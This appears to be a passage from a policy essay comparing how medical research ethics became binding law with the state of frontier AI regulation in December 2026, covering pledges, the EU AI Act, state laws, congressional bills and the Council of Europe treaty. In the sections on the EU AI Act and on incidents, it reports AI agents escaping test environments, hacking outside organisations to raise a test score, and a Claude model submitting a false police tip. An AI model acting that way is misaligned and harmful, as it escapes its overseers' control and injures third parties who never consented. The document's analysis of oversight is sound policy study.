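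The French lag is 13.6 years from the directive, six from the report, three from the Milhaud affair or nine months from Gougy's question. None of these starting points is obviously wrong, and there is even a case for not timing France from a scandal at all. In the 1988 bill, *Proposition de loi relative aux essais chez l'Homme d'une substance à visée*, senators Huriet, Goetschy and colleagues complained that drug companies were taking their early trials abroad, and they wanted French law to match other European countries'. They did not mention a scandal. Their bill was about "trials on humans", and the phrase "protection of persons" entered the title only later. Léchopier suspects that the phrase made it easier to present the legalisation of such trials to parliament.

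The starting date for New Zealand is also disputable. Green's colleagues published their figures in 1984, three years before the magazine article, and counting from their paper gives ten years. For Japan, counting from 2012 instead of 2013 gives five years. For Alder Hey, the table counts from the inquiry's report, which is late because an inquiry begins only after something has become public.

Laws that were not attributed to a scandal took about as long. Denmark passed its act three years after its 1989 expert report, and France took six years from its 1982 report. Norway's parliament passed a health research act on 20 June 2008, three years after the 2005 official report it was based on, according to the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *The Health Research Act*. The comparison is rough, because counting from a finished report leaves out a year or more of work that counting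 from a scandal would include. Still, it gives little support to the idea that legislators move much faster under pressure, and scandals seem to matter more for whether legislators start.

### From a statute to a working rule

All these figures measure the time until a law passed, but researchers may not have to change what they do until some time later. China's ban on implanting gene-edited embryos took effect after two months, Denmark's act after three, and the Japanese and Norwegian acts after about a year. New Zealand's governor-general signed the Health and Disability Commissioner Act on 20 October 1994, but New Zealand Legislation's *Health and Disability Commissioner Act Commencement Order 1996* (1996) brought Part 4, which deals with complaints, into force only on 1 July 1996. Counting to that date increases the New Zealand lag from just over seven years to nine.

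France was slowest. In August 1989 the deputy Brochard pointed out in *Question écrite n° 16734* that the government had issued none of the decrees the new law needed. The ministry replied that the duties to inform people and obtain their consent already applied, but four draft decrees were still out for consultation. On 1 October 1990, 21 months after the law passed, officials were only starting to set up the review committees. AP-HP's *Circulaire DPHM/01/08 N° 90-3 du 1 octobre 1990* (1990) told them to begin at once, without waiting for the next decree.

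The Danish government's explanation for this was that France had no regional committees to build on, whereas Denmark's had been running for more than a decade. The explanation is convincing, and it counts in favour of voluntary systems, which can shorten the last stage of a law by years even if they don't speed up the first.

France took longer with a later law. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais cliniques la loi française est l'une des plus avancées* reported that a March 2012 law extending the 1988 act still lacked its implementing decree almost four years later. Counting that law, the median wait across the seven national statutes here is 12 months. The wait for the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, adopted in 2014, was nearly eight years.

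Revising an existing law can be quicker, particularly with an outside deadline. Denmark replaced its act on research ethics committees in May 2003 to implement the EU's clinical trials directive. The first parts applied from 1 June 2003 and the main rules on drug trials from 1 May 2004, according to *Forskningsetik og ændret lov om videnskabsetisk komitésystem* (Kamper-Jørgensen, 2004).

### Treaties: quick to start, slow to spread

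The Oviedo Convention entered into force about 35 and a half years after the Declaration of Helsinki. Drafting took almost seven of those years, and only the last two years and eight months came after governments could sign the convention.

The final stage was short largely because the treaty needed only five ratifications to enter into force. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights needed 35 and took more than nine years.

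According to the Council of Europe's chart of ratifications, the convention reached 23 ratifications, equal to half of today's 46 member states, in September 2009, 12 years and 5 months after it opened. By the end of 2011, 29 states had ratified. No other state did so for eleven and a half years, until Andorra in June 2023. Armenia ratified in October 2025, and when its ratification took effect in February 2026, almost 29 years after the convention opened, the convention bound 31 of the 46 members.

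Among those 31 states, the median time from signature to ratification is about four years. Albania signed and ratified on the same day. France signed on the first day, 4 April 1997, and ratified more than 14 years later, on 13 December 2011. Six other states have signed but not ratified, and four of them signed on the same day as France. Including these six raises the median to 4 years and 10 months.

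France and Denmark both passed national laws before the treaty. France ratified it 23 years after passing its own statute, and Denmark seven years after. For these two countries, the time to ratification measures how long the government took to endorse internationally what it already required at home. A country that needed the treaty to protect its patients might have acted quite differently.

### The cases that never finished

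The larger problem is that the table includes only scandals that led to a statute, because a lag cannot be calculated without an end date. The median of these cases therefore cannot be used to predict how long a new scandal will take to produce a law, since it may never produce one.

Several scandals led to something short of a statute. Neisser's syphilis injections led to a ministry's instruction in Prussia. The cancer-cell injections in Brooklyn and the hepatitis study at Willowbrook contributed to a grant rule. In Britain, the death of Phillip Jones and the incubator trial in Stoke-on-Trent led to guidance at most. Hedgecoe adds the TGN1412 trial of 2006, in which a new antibody left six healthy volunteers in London critically ill, as another disaster that changed the ethics review system only slightly.

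Including the six scandals that no statute followed, there are thirteen, and the median time to a statute is New Zealand's 7.3 years. Adding one more scandal without a statute, such as the Lübeck vaccine deaths of 1930, which were followed only by guidelines, would leave no finite median, because half of the scandals would have no statute.

Some of the "nevers" are really very long lags. British trials on healthy volunteers came under a statutory rule in 2004, when the EU's directive took effect, twenty years after Jones died. It would be odd to credit his death with that rule, and the median is the same either way.

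The treaty rows have the same gap, since they omit the failed attempt at a worldwide ban on cloning babies. Failed domestic bills are missing as well, including Mondale's proposals of 1968 and 1971 and the British Patients' Association's draft of 1977. Denmark's bill could have failed too. It combined the ethics committees with rules on embryo research, and in the health committee's report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over forslag til lov om et videnskabsetisk komitésystem* (1992), one party warned that members who fully supported the committees might vote against the whole law because of the embryo rules.

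The medians react very differently to these choices:

| Clock | Change | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to rule | Start at Helsinki instead of Nuremberg | 42 | 25 |
| Scandal to statute | Start New Zealand in 1984 instead of 1987 | 3 | 3 |
| Scandal to statute | Start France in March 1988 instead of 1985 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Scandal to statute | Add six scandals that led to no statute | 3 | 7.3 |
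| Code to treaty | Start at Nuremberg instead of Helsinki | 35.5 | 52.3 |

Using a different date for one scandal moves the median by at most a year, but starting from the other code moves it by about 17 years, the time between the two codes. Neither code is a natural starting point for every case. Diplomats had a draft of the covenant's clause on experiments by 1955, nine years before the Declaration of Helsinki, so the 11.8 years in the table is not the time it took to turn Helsinki into a treaty.

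The short lags are also misleading where drafts existed before the scandal. Kefauver's hearings began in 1959, so his law took about three years rather than three months. The American grant policy was six years old when the Tuskegee story broke, and counting from that policy, the National Research Act took more than eight years. China prohibited the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003 but did not make it a crime until 17 years later.

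## What binds frontier AI developers in December 2026

Frontier AI developers already face, all at once, most of the kinds of rule that medicine acquired between 1947 and 2014. Their oldest joint pledges date from July 2023. Since then, the European Union and California have attached penalties to some of the same promises, while the US Congress has passed no such law. The table groups the rules and pledges by who can penalize a company for ignoring them.

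| Instrument | Date | Who can penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Nobody directly |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Nobody |
| US early-access framework | June 2026 | Officially nobody; in practice the Commerce Department |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | The European Commission, indirectly |
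| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024; fines since August 2026 | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | The state attorney general |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened September 2024 | Nobody, since it is not in force |

### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They agreed to let outsiders report flaws, mark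 AI-generated content, and publish what each model can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to use AI to work on major social problems.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric for the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52% (54% in the published version). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

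These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so scores zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the 17% probably understates what they do. But outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is keeping its promise, and the pledge gave nobody the right to check. American medical schools had a worse record fifteen years after the Nuremberg Code, when few departments of medicine had any written procedure for clinical research.

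Voluntary pledges do have advantages. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, several people said the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. The commitments also let policymakers see a prototype of a policy in use before writing it into law. British doctors' ethics committees had much the same advantages in the 1970s.

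American consumer law gives the promises a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its own practices. The law does not stop a company from openly dropping a promise, since that deceives nobody.

### Seoul, and the companies' own frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, and four others signed later. The commitments went further than the White House promises. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

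METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, so 60% of the 20 signatories had kept their easiest promise, which was to publish a framework.

The promise to pause training has held up less well. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge from the third version. An Anthropic executive told the magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

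It's a reasonable argument for any one company, and also the standard argument for a law that binds every company. It also shows how easily these texts can change. A company's management can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, whereas the World Medical Association needed a vote of national associations to change the Declaration of Helsinki, and its disputes over placebos went on in public for years.

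### The accord of September 2026

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. It came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and hacked into other organisations. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 promises, did not sign it.

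Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, during both training and deployment, which should also keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
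- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord acknowledges that codifying its measures in laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

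Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its leaders (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

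In early December the task force obtained dates from the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

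The accord partly resembles the US Public Health Service's 1966 grant policy. Under both, an institution sets up its own reviewers by a deadline and leaves the standard to them. But a university that missed the 1966 deadline could not apply for its next grant. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken its word to the president, which could have serious consequences if it needs the government's goodwill, but no one can rely on the president to object.

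### An American licence without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies for early access to their new models. The White House described the order as a way for companies to share models voluntarily. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and the final version allowed 30. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text and, as Newsday reported, did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

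The arrangement looked much less voluntary ten days later, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order itself disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

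This framework is very unusual on the three tests of legalization. It imposes almost no formal obligation, yet it is the only instrument in the table that has taken a frontier model off the market. It is also imprecise. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a company can't look up what it has to do to avoid what happened to Anthropic.

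The Pentagon's secret 1953 policy on human experiments had the same fault. Drug regulation is a better model. The Food and Drug Administration can halt a trial, but a statute sets out its powers, published regulations set the requirements, and the company can dispute the decision. An unwritten power works quickly and suits a government that dislikes regulation, but its use depends entirely on who holds office and what they want from the company at the time.

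### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU has the strongest binding law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, so the Act as a whole did not grow out of the companies' pledges. But the proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and contained no rules for general-purpose models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act" after ChatGPT appeared. In December 2023, five months after the White House commitments, legislators agreed on a new chapter for general-purpose models, which is the part of the Act that binds frontier developers.

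That chapter has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales. Developers can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

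These duties are vague, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

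Much like Good Clinical Practice, the code gets its force from a law that refers to it, but it is slightly weaker because companies can lawfully refuse to sign. It also comes closer than any other official text to the Seoul promise. Signatories undertake to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, though each company makes the initial judgment itself.

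The first test of the Commission's powers is under way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) says in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

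The companies have a reasonable defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers questioned that reading in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

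American rules for medical research cover experiments but not ordinary treatment. The AI Act does the opposite, covering products but largely not experiments. That makes sense if the danger comes from what customers do with a finished model. It makes much less sense if an AI agent hacks a stranger's server before the agent is released. Like the patients in Beecher's article, the stranger never agreed to take part in the experiment.

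### California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms their models caused. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the bills that followed in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, and that all three would require large developers to publish their safety protocols.

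California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

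Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and the state holds the company to it, but the law doesn't set how safe a model has to be. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore act against a company that breaks its commitments, but can do little if those commitments are weak to begin with.

SB 53 holds developers to safety frameworks they write themselves, so vague wording in a framework makes the legal duty vague too. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

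New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version is close to California's law and no longer bars releases. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

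These sums are tiny for the companies concerned. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than a million times a $1 million fine. The EU's 3% of yearly sales is a much larger threat. Even when the fine is small, a lawsuit from an attorney general means disclosure and bad publicity, which may worry a company more.

Both state laws also define incidents narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls or monitoring. An agent that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers without causing injury or damage might well fall outside the definition. An early federal draft would have dropped the harm requirement, but it left out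 the deception clause.

### Which pledges became duties

Several clauses in these laws are recognisable from the pledges.

| Pledge | Made in | Legal duty today |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | White House, 2023 | EU AI Act |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House, 2023 | EU AI Act; SB 53, through the framework |
| Publish what a model can and cannot do | White House, 2023 | SB 53 |
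| Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027 |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high | Seoul, 2024 | None in either state law; in the EU's code for its signatories |

Companies scored worst on their promise to secure model weights. Since January, California has required large developers to describe how they protect those weights. CSIS sees an emerging consensus among regulators on safety frameworks, and the table supports that. Companies had already written such frameworks, so legislators could require them without deciding what they should contain.

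California turned the promise to publish a framework into a statute 16 months after the Seoul summit, whereas an enforceable American rule came eighteen and a half years after the Nuremberg Code. It is harder to say exactly who copied whom, because Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which also required a written safety protocol, three months before Seoul, and Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023. Wiener and the companies were probably drawing on the same few ideas.

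American legislators have left out the promise to stop, the commitment that would cost a company most. New York had a version of it but dropped it.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is now considering whether to give that decision to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

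| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with power to block a model | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block a model |
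| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm to third parties |

The FRONTIER bill has changed the most. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July 2026, after a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its contents: model cards (short public documents describing a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Companies had already promised nearly all of this in one commitment or another. The July bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, which the Foundation for American Innovation noted with approval. The revised bill would leave stronger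 state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

MONITOR would turn the government's present practice into law by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic discovered in June that it faced roughly this requirement, though it was unwritten.

SAFE AI departs furthest from the pledges. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and the text is still a discussion draft. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how quickly a developer's models improve or the resources that go into them. The center could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No company has signed a pledge of that kind. The official Tuskegee panel proposed the nearest medical equivalent, an independent board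 with authority over human experiments, but Congress declined to create it.

It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though Maloy is the sole Republican. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim reasonably calls that a very long wait at the current pace of AI. It is still slightly shorter than the wait in France, which was only beginning to set up its research ethics committees 21 months after its law passed.

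All three will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe, which produced the Oviedo Convention, opened for signature a treaty on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. When Albania signed the treaty in June 2026, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories and called it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

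The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force, although some web pages describe it as in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. Bosnia and Herzegovina, a member state, ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe listed no signature or ratification of the treaty in November. At least two of the next three ratifications must therefore come from member states, and the treaty will start to bind its parties a little over three months after the fifth. The Oviedo Convention, which also needed five ratifications, entered into force two years and eight months after it opened for signature. The AI treaty had been open for two years and three months in early December.

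The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would bind states, as the Oviedo Convention does, and leave them to adjust their own law. They would have to protect principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, assess the risks of AI systems, and report to a conference of the parties. The convention would not empower any court to hear complaints or anyone to fine a company.

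The treaty's main weakness as a rule for AI developers is in Article 3, which applies the treaty in full only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which do not have to be laws.

Three parties had filed declarations on how they would apply the treaty to private companies before Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it, according to the Dutch government treaty database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures instead. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little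 or nothing to the existing duties of developers who sell in Europe.

The treaty also excludes national defence and, like the AI Act, most research on systems not yet made available for use. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States, where most leading developers are based, signed in 2024 but has not filed a declaration. If it ratified, it could choose other appropriate measures, and an administration that believes in self-policing could argue that the September accord was one.

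## Whether the conditions that worked in medicine hold for AI

After the September accord, American AI companies are roughly where British medical researchers were in 1967. They have promised to review their own work, and the government has welcomed the promise without giving it legal force. Such promises in medicine became law when several conditions held at the same time. The table compares those conditions with the position of AI in December 2026.

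| What helped in medicine | For AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A scandal in the general press | Partly present | The clearest victims are chatbot users, while the bills in Congress target more extreme dangers |
| A draft law in officials' hands | Present | Three rival bills |
| No easier alternative left | Absent | The accord is less than ten weeks old |
| Agreement among experts | Partly present | They disagree about what a law should do |
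| A champion with power | Partly present | Company leaders want a law, but many legislators distrust them |
| A penalty that reaches the researcher | Present in the EU, partly present in the US | American powers are unwritten or small |

### Incidents and their victims

In the best-known incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face. They also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

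The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two other incidents, one in May at RubyGems, a public library of code, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks the unclear scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) reported that one Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

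AI safety now gets the attention outside the field that Tuskegee lacked for decades. Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) describes a September in which fears about AI safety took over public debate, triggered by the Hugging Face break-in and the very public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha also counts at least one such alarm a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. Congress has passed no frontier AI law after any of them. Newspaper coverage of the Brooklyn cancer injections likewise led only to a condition on grants.

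The victims are a bigger problem for the comparison with medicine. A hacked company has lawyers and a security team, and no injured person has come to represent these incidents as the Tuskegee men came to represent the syphilis study. The Australian breach could be an exception if it harmed patients.

Lawsuits over ChatGPT do involve identifiable people. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

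If the allegations in these lawsuits hold up, the cases are much closer to thalidomide than a break-in at a software company is. But the people in them used a product that was already on sale, so Congress could respond with a law on children and chatbots that did nothing about what a laboratory tests before release. The thalidomide scandal is a precedent both for getting a law passed and for changing its focus, because it rescued a stalled bill but gave Senator Kefauver safety rules when he had wanted lower prices.

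Outsiders exposed most of the medical scandals. Peter Buxtun leaked documents about Tuskegee, and two journalists broke the New Zealand story. AI companies deserve credit for reporting many of their incidents themselves, but this lets them choose when the news comes out. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that regulators wonder whether the companies' habit of publishing bad news on Friday nights and weekends is deliberate. Amodei visited the White House in late September but did not mention the incidents on government websites. Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October and published its account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

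For a scandal to lead to law, legislators also need a text they can pass, and AI is better placed in this respect than most of the medical cases were. Congress has three bills, and Amodei has published the outline of a fourth approach.

Plainly, no government has run out of alternatives to binding law on AI. In 1977 British ministers could reject a statute on medical research because the Royal College of Physicians already had committees in place, and President Trump can now point to the accord for the same purpose. The accord's first deadline is 31 December, so self-policing has not had time to fail. If a company missed the deadline, or an AI agent escaped after the new controls were in place, the accord would start to look inadequate, as the Japanese guidelines did after the valsartan scandal. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing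 whether to give the accord legal force, so the accord might also become the first draft of a law.

### What the experts agree on

By the time legislators acted on medical research, doctors mostly agreed on what made an experiment ethical, though they argued about who should judge it. AI researchers agree less about the standards for their own work.

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 AI workers had signed it a day later (Nolan, 2026), and by 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company, saying it expected that "at some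 point in the future" the world would need to pace AI's advance (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

American doctors produced nothing like this before 1966, and James Shannon had to overrule his own advisers to get a grant rule at all. But the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down. They did not say when anyone should use it or what researchers must do in the meantime, whereas the Nuremberg Code set out researchers' duties in ten points. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to go much further than the signatories and stop training new ones.

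The companies are also split over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending them. Three days later it said it had never advocated a ban, but it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who have founded a non-profit laboratory to study AI's effects on society, raise a more basic objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and very capable models to remain widely available. If so, rules aimed at a few developers cannot be the main protection, because the danger will also come from models those rules don't reach. They want to put resilience at the centre, making society better able to withstand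 misuse and accidents, with model alignment as one defence among many. They think leaders of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics both wrongly believe that capabilities decide everything.

They concede that slowing down can provide valuable time, so the two camps are closer than they sound. A law could require developers to test their models while hospitals and power companies improve their defences. The camps disagree about whether dangerous abilities can stay inside a few companies long enough for a rule on those companies to matter. If they can, a licensing system like the one for drugs makes sense, but if a comparable model is soon free to download, licensing the first one would delay access only briefly.

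Resilience is also politically difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for it over restrictions on what companies may release, but also has to explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Medicine's grant rule took a single order, while strengthening hospitals, software and public institutions takes money and many separate decisions. Meanwhile, a legislator who dislikes a frontier AI bill can find a serious expert who thinks it aims at the wrong target, which was harder for opponents of medical ethics review.

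### No licence to lose

In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, Véliz shows that a code can be enforced without being law, using the example of a doctor who can lose the right to practise for having a sexual relationship with a patient. Véliz argues that computer scientists and engineers should also need a licence, which they currently don't. The two main associations for computing professionals, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel members, but Mittelstadt (2019) pointed out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that expelled members can go on working as before.

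Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development*, describe the problem an individual developer faces. Suppose a developer finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing it would make the tool perform worse. The developer can complain and risk being replaced, or keep quiet. If every developer of risky systems held a licence and followed the same code, the company could not find a replacement willing to leave the tool as it is. That would also solve the problem for companies, which are tempted to cut corners when their competitors do.

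This is a good account of why pledges by individuals or single companies tend to fail, but medical research supports it less well than it seems to. Medical licences existed throughout the period of the abuses that Beecher described. Research changed when funders could stop grants and drug regulators could refuse data. Many people who run trials have no medical licence. AI has no licensed profession, but it can probably do without one if the state can penalise the company.

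AI researchers have had some power without a licence because companies compete to hire them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it is plausible. The recruits' influence depends on companies needing researchers. If AI replaces the best researchers, as some forecasters expect within a year or so, both that influence and the licence that Strümke and colleagues propose would be much less effective.

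### Company leaders who ask for a law

Henry Beecher publicised abuses in his own field and opposed government regulation. He was a fair comparison for AI's leaders in 2023, when seven companies had just made their promises to the White House and some leaders wanted rules only on terms the companies would set, but the comparison is much weaker now.

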